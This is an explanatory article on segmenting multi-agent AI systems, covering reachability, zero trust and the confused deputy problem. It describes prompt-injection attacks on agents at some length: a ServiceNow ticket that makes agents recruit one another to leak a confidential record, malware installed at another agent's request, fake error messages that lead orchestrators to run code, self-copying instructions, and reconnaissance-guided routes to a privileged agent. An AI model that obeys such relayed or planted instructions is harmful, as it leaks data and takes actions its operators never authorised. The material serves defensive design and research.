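# Segmentation in multi-agent AI systems: unrestricted agent-to-agent messaging and undocumented debug or admin channels

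## What is a multi-agent system, and what does it mean to segment one?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide work among themselves. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a file system, a database or a mailbox. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) adds that each agent keeps private state and that agents interact through communication channels or a shared environment.

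Segmenting a multi-agent system means sorting its agents, and the services they use, into groups and limiting contact between the groups to a list of permitted paths. If one agent starts to act against its operator's intent, the boundary of its group should limit how far the harm spreads. Network engineers developed this approach for ordinary computers years before anyone connected language models to each other, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

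### An office with five agents

A company might use five agents to process the invoices its suppliers send by e-mail. A mail agent reads the inbox, a records agent looks up purchase orders, a payments agent prepares bank transfers, and a calendar agent books calls with suppliers when there is a discrepancy. The fifth is an orchestrator, an agent or program that hands tasks to other agents and collects their results. When an invoice comes in, the mail agent reports the supplier and the amount to the orchestrator, which has the records agent look for a matching order. If there is one, the orchestrator has the payments agent prepare the transfer. All five agents keep notes in a common folder. This folder is a shared service, a component that several agents can use.

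Somebody chose the setting that determines who may message whom in this office, or left it at its default. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) runs its experiments in magelab, a framework that reads every agent's model, role, tools and connections from a single configuration file. *Kaer* (2026) describes a stricter system that prohibits direct contact between agents. Its orchestrator draws up an ordered plan, assigns each subtask to exactly one agent, and gives that agent the saved outputs of the earlier subtasks on which its own subtask depends.

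*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out that an agent's list of tools can include other agents. Someone who checked only the messaging rules would miss these connections.

### Chains, stars and meshes

Three arrangements of agents are common. In a chain, agents run in a fixed order and each receives the previous agent's output. In a star, agents communicate only through a central orchestrator; a tree is a star in which some of those agents orchestrate other agents of their own. In a mesh, agents message each other directly as peers, and no single agent controls the rest.

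Zhang (2026) identifies a different weakness in each arrangement in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols*, a working draft submitted to the body that writes internet standards. In a chain, someone can corrupt the content as agents pass it along. A star depends entirely on the orchestrator, which can read, alter, suppress or replay any message. In a mesh, it is hard to establish who an agent is and on whose behalf it acts, and any peer can overwhelm another with resource-intensive requests. Zhang reasons from the structure of each arrangement and offers no measurements. Hagag and colleagues took measurements and found no design that was safer in every case.

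Agents can also communicate without addressing each other individually. In a blackboard architecture, as the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it, they read from and write to a common store, much as the five office agents do with their folder. Some systems broadcast messages to the whole group. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) treats broadcast and peer-to-peer messaging as the two main types.

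### The system as a graph

All of these can be drawn as a diagram in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from one agent to another wherever the first can send something to the second. Each arrow is a link with a direction. For example, the records agent might be able to answer the orchestrator but not contact any other agent. Mathematicians call this diagram a directed graph, and agent security researchers use it as their standard model, as in *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

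For N agents, an N-by-N table of zeros and ones holds the same information. In the convention of *MOC* (2026), the entry A(i, j) is 1 if agent i can send to agent j, and 0 if it can't. (Zhou and colleagues put the receiver first, so anyone comparing papers should check.)

The table, A, shows direct links, but security depends more on reachability, the set of agents that one agent can influence directly or through intermediaries. Agent j is reachable from agent i if a sequence of arrows leads from i to j. Multiplying the table by itself counts these sequences. Entry (i, j) of A² is the number of routes from i to j with exactly two links, the same entry of A³ is the number with three, and so on. Agent j is reachable if this entry is above zero in any power from A to Aᴺ⁻¹. Higher powers can be ignored because routes with N or more links must revisit an agent, so they don't reach any new ones.

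With five agents there are 20 ordered pairs of sender and receiver, and the arrangements compare as follows, taking the star's links to run both ways:

| Arrangement | Direct links | Pairs in which one agent can reach the other | Longest route needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 10 | 4 links |
| Star | 8 | 20 | 2 links |
| Mesh | 20 | 20 | 1 link |

The star has fewer than half as many links as the mesh but the same reachability. In the office, the mail agent has no direct link to the payments agent, but a phrase from an invoice can still pass through the mail agent's report to the orchestrator and then into the instructions for a transfer. Every such route in the star runs through the orchestrator, so someone could inspect messages there.

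Shared services also connect agents. If all five agents read and write the common folder, anything one of them writes there can influence the other four, so even the chain goes from 10 reachable pairs to 20.

Reachability sets an upper limit on how far a harmful instruction can spread. An arrow in the diagram means that text can travel from one agent to another, but whether a harmful instruction survives the orchestrator's summary has to be tested by experiment. The diagram can also go out of date, because in some systems agents create other agents while they work and write the prompts for them.

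### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one that acts against its operator's intent, whatever the cause. The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which someone places text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. An invoice could also carry hidden text.

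A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a document as one run of text. Developers try to train models to give instructions priority, or try to mark which passages are data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes these efforts as laying a distinction over a technology that inherently lacks it. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a form field, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that a complete fix may never come. The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with authority of its own that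 an outsider can persuade to use it on the outsider's behalf.

An attacker can also poison an agent's memory, so that false or malicious notes steer it in later sessions, or exploit its tools. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys tool descriptions that bias an agent before it calls the tool, and backdoors implanted in advance and activated by particular interactions. Jing and colleagues trace most of these attacks to one structural fault, in which content that should have stayed data gains control over the agent. An attacker who has stolen an agent's credentials can instead act under its name. Sometimes there is no attacker, as with the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026.

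An attack can also reach an agent through other agents. Zhou and colleagues distinguish *attack agents*, which the attacker controls, from *infected agents*, which started out benign but were misled by messages from other agents. The distinction matters in practice because an infected agent can keep passing on the harmful content after the operator has cut off the source.

The cause of a compromise matters fairly little for segmentation. Nobody can guarantee that an agent that reads strangers' e-mail won't be compromised, so the designer has to decide in advance what it could reach if it were.

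### What network engineers had already learned

Corporate networks used to put their defences at the edge. A firewall stood between the internet and the company, and most machines inside it could contact most others. Engineers call this a flat network, and its weakness is lateral movement, the spread of an attack from one compromised component to others in the same system. The US standards institute NIST's reference text, *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), observes that nothing hinders this movement once an attacker is past the perimeter.

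They compare the area inside a perimeter to an airport's departure area, where everyone is trusted equally after passing through one security checkpoint. The checkpoint cannot affect what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible, with checkpoints close to whatever needs protection.

Segmentation shrinks the part of a network that an attacker can reach. Traditional *macrosegmentation* divides a network into a few large pieces, such as development machines and production machines. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a company that puts all its data-centre servers into one segment, potentially exposing them all to any compromised laptop. *Microsegmentation* lets each server communicate only with the servers it needs for its job.

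Segmentation depends on default deny, a rule that blocks any contact nobody has explicitly permitted. If a system instead allows everything except known dangers, every connection that nobody thought about stays open.

Zero trust takes this reasoning further. Rose and colleagues state its central principle as "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from inside the building must meet the same requirements as one from outside, and permission to use one resource does not grant permission to use another. US defence agencies were working on a similar design before the term "zero trust" existed, and in 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicised the case against relying on perimeters. John Kindervag later coined the term at the research firm Forrester. A 2021 presidential order required US agencies to adopt zero trust principles.

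The NIST text lists microsegmentation among three ways of building a zero-trust system, even though it also says that zero trust protects resources and "not network segments". It rejects the idea that membership of a segment proves anything about the member.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this carries over to agents. It proposes that an agent be unable to send data anywhere unless it has been given explicit permission. Its case for enforcing this outside the agent rests on an old rule of network design, that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. An agent that outsiders can manipulate doesn't meet that condition, because it would be enforcing the restriction on itself and couldn't reliably block its own leaks.

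Zero trust has a limit that also applies to agents. It verifies the identity behind a request, and a hijacked agent still passes that check. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) makes this point about agents on supercomputers, where a correctly authenticated agent can still act outside its task. Rose and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people, in that a thief with a personnel officer's credentials and computer may still get into the employee database. In the office, segmentation can keep the calendar agent away from the bank, but it can't stop the payments agent from paying a fraudulent invoice, because paying invoices is that agent's job.

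### Task traffic and control traffic

The messages described so far have all been task traffic, meaning messages about the work itself, such as "Prepare the transfer for this invoice." Messages that raise the payments agent's transfer limit, change its standing instructions, read its logs or restart it after a crash are control traffic. Rose and colleagues want the two kept apart, with the components that decide on access communicating over a network that ordinary machines can't directly enter. Tran and colleagues likewise place the policy controls in a trusted zone that the agents can't reach.

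An agent that can send control traffic can change the rules that confine it. Language models add a complication because they receive both a new standing instruction and a line in an invoice as text. If control messages arrive through the same inbox as tasks, an attacker can write a task that imitates a control message.

Paths for control traffic tend to be powerful. CISA notes that a management network often occupies a particularly trusted position and is "ideally" subject to stringent controls, which suggests that some networks lack them. Debug and admin channels, which engineers use to test, inspect or manage a system, also usually carry more authority than ordinary channels.

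Segmentation therefore depends on an accurate list of links, which is presumably why guidance from the US Department of Defense puts data flow mapping before segmentation. The list can be wrong because it permits links that no task needs. For example, the calendar agent can message the payments agent because the default setting let every agent message every other and nobody changed it. The list can also omit links that work, such as a test connection that a contractor opened while installing the payments agent and never closed. A graph drawn from the configuration file would show the unnecessary link but not the forgotten one.

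## Why does letting any agent message any other weaken security?

### More links than the work needs

If each of n agents can message every other, there are n(n − 1) one-way links, so ten agents have 90 links and a hundred have 9,900. An agent that joins n others adds 2n links, one to and one from each existing agent, so each newcomer takes more work to review than the last. In a star network, where agents exchange messages only with a central hub, each newcomer adds two links regardless of the network's size.

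The invoice office needs eight links when arranged as a star with the orchestrator at the center. Letting any agent message any other would add twelve more, including one from the mail agent to the payments agent. Text sent over that link would arrive exactly as the mail agent wrote it, bypassing any check at the orchestrator.

Someone also has to decide what may pass over each link. An administrator can do that for eight links and probably won't for 9,900.

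The count weights all links equally, but many of the twelve may be harmless. How much a link helps an attacker depends on how the receiving agent handles messages and what it has permission to do.

### How a message becomes an instruction

Prompt injection exploits a model's inability to separate instructions from data reliably, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls "attribution confusion". This weakness is harder to address in messages between agents than in e-mail or web pages. A developer can train a model to treat everything in an e-mail as information and ignore any instructions in it, but the payments agent has to follow the orchestrator's instructions to do its job. Many messages between agents also combine data and instructions, such as "Invoice 4417 matches the order, pay today".

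Newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions, but some are much better than others. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests attacks on agents in simulated workplaces, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions hidden in its environment in 9.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 56.3%.

Whether an agent follows a malicious instruction also depends on where the instruction appears. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical malicious instructions in 36 kinds of location, such as files and application records, while agents worked on long tasks. In the coding tasks, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. The agent seems to obey more readily in places where it expects to find directions, and a message from another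 agent is plausibly such a place. When injections failed, agents mostly ignored them without explicitly rejecting them, so an operator may get no warning of an attempted attack.

### Borrowed authority

Suppose a calendar agent has no access to the bank but can message a payments agent that does. If the payments agent acts on the message with its own permissions, the calendar agent in effect has those permissions too, and so does anyone who can get text into a calendar invitation. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

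The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it stored usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

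Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence for its home directory. The compiler could not specify which authority it meant to use for a particular file. Hardy rejects the option of having the compiler check file names, because the programmer would have to know every sensitive file in advance, including those added later. His remedy is a *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. For the compiler to write to the billing file, the customer would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the customer didn't have.

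Agents that serve several requesters are in the same position as the compiler. If any agent can message any other and receivers do what they are asked, every agent's effective permissions approach the combined permissions of the whole system. Giving the calendar agent access only to calendars therefore does little to restrict it.

A small case of this kind appears in *Agent-to-Agent Communications*, the documentation of one person's home system. It runs ten agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. A main agent handles the owner's messages, while restricted agents converse with family members and groups. One restricted agent sent a request to the main agent, which ran the mail program on its behalf, and the owner's private e-mail appeared in the restricted agent's session. (No firm limit would have stopped the restricted agent from running the mail program itself at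 the time, so messaging was one way in and perhaps not the only one.)

The owner switched off messaging between agents and later restored it with new controls. Each agent can now run only the commands on its list, unless the owner approves another. The restricted agents can no longer use the mail tools directly. OpenClaw also labels every message between agents with its sender, which the agents can't forge.

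In March 2026 the owner ran eight tests and recorded a pass for each. In three of them, the owner told a restricted agent to get private mail through the main agent, and each time the restricted agent refused to send the request. This is reassuring about those agents when they are working properly. A compromised one might send the request, and the outcome would then depend on the main agent, which has access to the mail and only written instructions to refuse. None of the tests checked whether the main agent would refuse. According to the documentation, a restricted agent could in theory still persuade the main agent, but the risk is low.

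Agents can comply just as readily with people. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners and disclosed 124 e-mail records. They refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious.

### Helpers the designer never considered

In the home system the owner at least wrote down which agents could message each other. Other platforms let agents find helpers by themselves.

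ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how three default settings let Now Assist agents recruit one another. The default language model supported agent discovery, and the platform automatically grouped agents deployed to the same chat assistant into one team and marked each agent as discoverable when it was published. If an agent couldn't finish a task alone, a background component searched its team for the most suitable helper. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know this component exists.

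The researcher, Aaron Costello, deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises help-desk tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He then set up an ordinary account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. He filed a ticket from this account and, in its description, told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into it, with help from other agents if necessary.

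When the administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the platform brought in the records agent, which copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection stayed on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and to e-mail records out of the company.

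By default, the agents ran with the privileges of the person who started the task, in this case the administrator, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's access rules would have refused the ordinary user, but they let the administrator's agents through, so they failed to protect the confidential ticket even though they worked correctly. The agents played the same role as the compiler in Hardy's accident.

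ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Costello doesn't really dispute that the behavior was intended, and The Hacker News quotes him as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". No component violated its specification, so there was no ordinary bug to patch, but the defaults are still open to criticism. Under default deny, a new agent would be undiscoverable at first, and an administrator would have to list the helpers it needs. ServiceNow's defaults instead leave customers to notice the links and remove them.

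AppOmni advises customers to split agents into teams by task and to have a person approve powerful actions, since the attack works only on tools that run unsupervised. Separate teams would have kept the first agent from enlisting a records agent, though it would still have read the malicious ticket. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such behaviour, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. ServiceNow's confirmation makes the behaviour itself hard to doubt, but the attack was a researcher's demonstration, not a theft from a customer.

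### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

The argument so far assumes that an agent will do what another agent asks. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* on 18 models from the first half of 2025 and slightly earlier. They gave each model access to a command line and tried to make it install malware through a prompt from the user, hidden text in a document, and a request from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models (94.4%) installed the malware when the user prompted them, 15 (83.3%) when they read the hidden text, and all 18 when the other agent asked.

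Those percentages count a model as vulnerable if it gave in even once in up to 18 attempts, made up of six different prompts with up to three runs each. The results for the individual prompts give a better idea of how much the route mattered. Here are some of the models, with the number of prompts that succeeded:

| Model | From the user | In a document | Through another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
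| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | 74% | 58% | 81% |

On average the other agent did only slightly better than the user. The large gaps are in models that resisted the other two routes well, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 4. For those models, the safety that a developer measured in a single agent didn't carry over to a pair. (*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) quotes lower figures for the same study, 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%, presumably from an earlier version.)

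It is less clear that the models obeyed because the request came from an agent. In the user's prompt and the document, the command came with odd spellings or orders to disregard prior knowledge, which may have alerted some models. The other agent passed on the command alone. The receiving model's instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so complying was part of its assigned role.

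A further test by Lupinacci and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking whether a machine is online. All three models tested still ran the malware when the instruction came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent extracted only the network address it needed from the message. With a more flexible file-search tool, the attack through another agent worked again on all three. What the receiving agent's tools could do mattered at least as much as where the instruction came from.

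Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied three complete frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. In their basic attack, a user asks the system to open a file or web page containing a fake error message, which says that the file must be run in order to read it. The agent that opens the file accurately reports the error. The orchestrator treats the report as another agent's description of a technical problem and has a different agent run the file.

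In the web version, systems ran the malicious code in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models. Three older styles of planted instruction succeeded in at most 1%. GPT-4o never ran such code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of the web trials.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents exchange from *metadata*, such as status reports and error messages, which the orchestrator uses to decide what happens next. Their attack travels in the metadata, so an agent can pass it on without doing anything that looks harmful, and safety training in the individual agents doesn't necessarily help. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

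These frameworks mostly routed work through a central orchestrator or a fixed rotation, so a system can fail this way even when agents can't all message each other. The failure requires a path from an agent that reads untrusted material to one that can do damage, and something along that path that acts on reports without checking them. Open messaging creates many more such paths, and most of them bypass the orchestrator, which is the natural place to check reports.

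#### Separating the sender from the wording

Both experiments leave it unclear how much of the effect comes from trust between agents and how much from harmful requests being turned into ordinary-looking work on the way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate the two. They wrote 30 harmful requests, each in a blunt version and a version that presented the same aim as routine work. For example, an order to give an attacker administrator rights became an access request with a ticket number. They compared sending a request directly to an *executor*, the model meant to carry it out, with sending it through a *planner*, which breaks it into steps. In some conditions, the executor's instructions said that the planner had validated and approved the task.

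The table gives the share of responses that a judging model rated as compliant. The last three rows use the routine-looking version.

| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Routine-looking request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Planner's output | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
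| Planner's output, "approved" | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Claiming that a planner had approved the task raised compliance by 11 percentage points for Gemini, 16 for DeepSeek and 2 for GPT, but lowered it by 17 for Claude (fourth row minus third). Rewording raised compliance in all four models, although in a larger set of 114 requests the effect remained for three and disappeared for Claude. Telling the executor to evaluate requests independently sharply reduced compliance.

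A planner could also protect the executor, but mainly by refusing. With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, compliance was 6.3% when the planner refused and 78.6% when the planner produced steps. The second rate was higher than when the same routine-looking requests were sent directly to the executor.

Liu and colleagues used small models without tools and measured willingness to comply, and their judging model counted more responses as compliant than two alternative judges did. The absolute rates are therefore not very reliable. Still, the effect went in opposite directions for Claude and the other models, which is enough to rule out a general law that models trust agents more than people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports similar inconsistency in how models rate advice from algorithms and from people.

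#### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have faced milder versions of the test. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) put agents, including some built on GPT-6 models and Claude Opus, in the role of auditors. Pressure from a peer shifted their judgment in 11 of 12 settings. A reviewer from another firm shifted it just as much, which suggests that the agents respond to colleagues' opinions in general rather than to close peers in particular. Biasing an audit estimate is also much less serious than installing malware.

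*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that in conversations between two agents, the one with lower status complied more often with unsafe requests. If that holds in working systems, an attacker gains more by compromising an orchestrator than one of its helpers, even if both have the same number of links to other agents.

*Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether agents could resist an adviser who deliberately gave bad advice, and found that current frontier models lacked vigilance. Doing well at a task without advice didn't predict resistance to bad advice. When the researchers had models put a value on the advised actions, the models generally rated the malicious ones below zero, so they were open to influence from advice they could recognise as bad. Good advice raised performance by about 20 percentage points on average, and teaching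 agents to ignore each other would give up that benefit.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports the clearest negative results. Attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents mostly failed, and in the one case where an agent revealed it, the other two didn't repeat it. In a second system, with a root agent and sub-agents, a prompt that failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the attackers repeated it up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that an agent that usually refuses a request may eventually comply if a compromised agent can keep repeating it.

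The experiments support the claim that passing a request through another agent can remove the signs that make it look malicious, and that some models, under some instructions, then comply where they would otherwise have refused. This is narrower than the claim that models trust other agents. A designer who can't predict which models will comply has good reason to limit which agents can send them requests.

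### What authenticating the sender proves

One alternative to restricting messaging is to leave it open but make every agent prove its identity. Microsoft recommends something close to this for high-risk systems. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven failure modes to the previous year's list, based on twelve months of test attacks on working agent systems. One of them is *inter-agent trust escalation*, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity, or more permissions than it has, to an orchestrator that doesn't check. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem, except that natural language causes the confusion.

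Microsoft advises operators to establish each agent's identity cryptographically instead of inferring it from the agent's place in the workflow. Every message should carry a verifiable identity, and an orchestrator shouldn't grant extra permissions because an agent claims a certain role. The experiments above mostly concern genuine agents passing on bad requests, while Microsoft's entry is about agents that misrepresent themselves. The company's summary gives rough frequencies for other failures, such as bypassing human approval, but doesn't include how often its testers gained extra permissions this way.

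Authentication stops an outsider from posing as the orchestrator and gives investigators a reliable record of who sent what, but it doesn't show that the sender is uncompromised. Costello's ticket agent was a genuine member of its team. In the home system, the main agent could have known exactly which restricted agent was asking. The file agents in the experiments by Triedman and colleagues accurately reported what they had read. A valid signature on every message would have changed none of these requests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes more generally that attacks that spread between agents don't require the attacker to have any access to the channels between them. The agents deliver the harmful text themselves, in their normal output.

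Verified identity is more useful when a program outside the model uses it to limit permissions. The program could give a request from the calendar agent only the calendar agent's permissions, which is roughly Hardy's remedy. Costello's test shows that it matters whose permissions the program picks. If the agents had been limited to what the ticket's author could do, they couldn't have read the confidential ticket.

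An agent that receives a message needs to know where the instructions in it came from, which is harder than knowing who sent it. For example, a signature on a mail agent's report is valid for the whole report, including any sentence the agent copied from a stranger's invoice. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes that every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, and that software should mark sensitive data when an agent reads it and block it from unauthorised destinations.

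## How does a compromise spread, and how much does the wiring matter?

An agent that obeys a malicious message can pass it on to others, which can do the same. Whether the compromise spreads or dies out depends partly on how many other agents each one contacts. A short formula that epidemiologists use to predict whether a disease will spread also works as a first approximation for agents.

### A simple epidemic model

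Suppose an infected agent contacts k others per round and each contact infects the receiver with probability b. The infected agent recovers with probability g per round, for example because its operator restarts it or because the harmful text drops out of its memory. It then stays infected for 1/g rounds on average and makes k/g contacts in that time. If almost everyone it contacts is still healthy, the number of agents it infects is

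R = bk/g

If R is above 1, each generation of infections is larger on average than the one before, and if it is below 1, the infection dies out.

If b = 0.1 and g = 0.5, one contact in ten succeeds and an infection lasts two rounds on average. In a mesh of twelve agents, each can contact 11 others, so R = 0.1 × 11 / 0.5 = 2.2. If the operator splits the mesh into three groups of four with no links between them, k falls to 3 and R to 0.6. One infected agent then leads to an average of 0.6 further infections, which lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1.5. At worst, the infection reaches all four agents in its group.

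The operator could also try to bring R below 1 without changing the links. In the full mesh, b would have to fall below about 4.5%. Faster cleaning alone wouldn't be enough, because R would still be 1.1 if every infected agent recovered after a single round.

Growth slows once healthy agents become scarce. If recovered agents can catch the infection again, the infected share of the population settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 55% when R is 2.2. In a system of only twelve agents, chance also has a large effect, and an outbreak can die out even though R is above 1.

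The formula leaves out several things that matter in real systems:

- **Fixed neighbours.** The formula assumes new contacts in every round, but most agents keep the same ones. With b = 0.9, k = 3 and g = 0.5, R comes to 5.4, although an agent with three neighbours can't infect more than three.
- **Hubs.** In a star of twelve agents, the average agent has fewer than two contacts, so R looks harmless at about 0.4. The agent in the middle has 11.
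- **Memory.** An agent can store harmful text and bring it up again long after the conversation in which it arrived.
- **Repeated exposure.** The formula treats each contact as a fresh roll of the dice. A model that refused a message once might refuse it every time, or might give in after enough repetitions.

It also assumes that the message arrives intact. Agents summarise and rewrite what they receive, so an instruction can fade along the way.

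### Instructions that copy themselves

The early experiments used older models, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiments are still useful for understanding how a compromise spreads.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) wrote an instruction that behaves much like a computer virus. An agent that follows it drops its task, does something for the attacker, and repeats the instruction in its output, where the next agent reads it. They placed the instruction in e-mails, PDFs and simulated web pages, which they gave to a chain of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent read the document, and the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote.

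The attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of what their predecessors had written than when every agent saw the complete message history. With partial histories, the infection ended if a single agent dropped the malicious instruction, but agents with complete histories could still read it in an earlier message. Sharing the full history therefore has the same effect as adding links that skip over the agents in between. An instruction that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent when histories were partial.

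The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was harder to infect because it often failed to act or produced an error, not because it recognised the attack. GPT-4o copied and executed the instruction more accurately once it had accepted it. A more capable model can have a lower b at first contact and still spread the attack more effectively afterwards.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents who chatted in random pairs, a setup much closer to the epidemic model. The infection started with one agent and reached everyone after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and about 11 turns in the town of 50, so five times as many agents took little more than twice as long. The number of infected agents grew almost exponentially at first and then levelled off.

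That happened only when the infection could stay in memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the infectious text 1.94 out of 10 on average, and the infection died out after about three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added words that manipulated the rating, the score rose to 10 and the infection took over the town. The agents met in the same way in both cases. In the model's terms, the attackers had lowered g. A memory system that ignored the inflated score would have stopped them without any change to the wiring.

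*Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, applied the idea to images earlier in 2024. It simulated up to one million agents that can process images, and according to its title, a single image can jailbreak them (get them past their safety training) "exponentially fast". Lee and Tiwari note that this attack works only on agents with tools for retrieving images. The formula gives exponential growth for any large, well-mixed population with R above 1, but few companies run agents that way. Their agents have fixed roles and partners, and an attacker usually wants to reach a particular one.

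### From an outward-facing agent to a privileged one

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of attack in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*. The attacker could plant text or images in web pages and files that an outward-facing agent would read, and could submit questions to the system like any other user. The target was an agent that could run commands and change files but took messages only from other agents. In the invoice office, the equivalent attack would go from the mail agent to the payments agent.

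Distance did protect the target against cruder attacks. Liang and colleagues first tried two existing methods that had fooled single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts. Neither got any of three multi-agent systems to carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file. In one system, a malicious pop-up fooled the browsing agent, but the command went no further.

They began their own attack by asking the system about itself. The agents described their roles and partners so freely that the diagram of the system reconstructed from their answers scored 0.94 on average, where 1 means every agent and link is correct. The attackers then chose a route and planted text that would look like a normal subtask to each agent along it.

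The experiments covered three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL), each arranged as a tree, chain, star, ring and mesh, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as the models. Depending on the combination, the privileged agent did what the attacker wanted in 40% to 78% of runs. Harmless diversions, such as running an unneeded diagnostic command, succeeded more often than harmful orders.

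For harmful orders, the average success rate was 61% in the star and 48% in the mesh. That 13-point gap was slightly smaller than the 16-point gap between two models of the same generation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (62%) and GPT-4o (46%).

Knowing the wiring mattered far more than either. When the attackers skipped the reconnaissance and had the first agent spread the instruction in all directions, harmful orders generally succeeded in under 10% of runs. Unlike an epidemic, this attack depended on knowing how the agents were connected. Hiding the connections is still a weak defence, because the agents readily disclosed them.

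#### How contamination fades or builds up

To choose a route, Liang and colleagues gave each agent a contamination score T between 0 and 1 and updated it every round:

new T = T + (1 − T) × mᵖ

Here m is the average score of the agents that send messages to this one, and the exponent p, which is above 1, makes weak contamination fade. With p = 1.4, if an agent's only sender is fully contaminated, its score goes straight from 0 to 1. If it has four senders, one fully contaminated and three clean, m is 0.25 and its score rises to 0.14.

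The clean senders dilute the contaminated one, whereas in the epidemic model a healthy neighbour does nothing to protect an agent from an infected one. Liang and colleagues compared the scores with how well the instruction's meaning survived at each agent in one framework. The scores were slightly too high but put the agents in roughly the right order.

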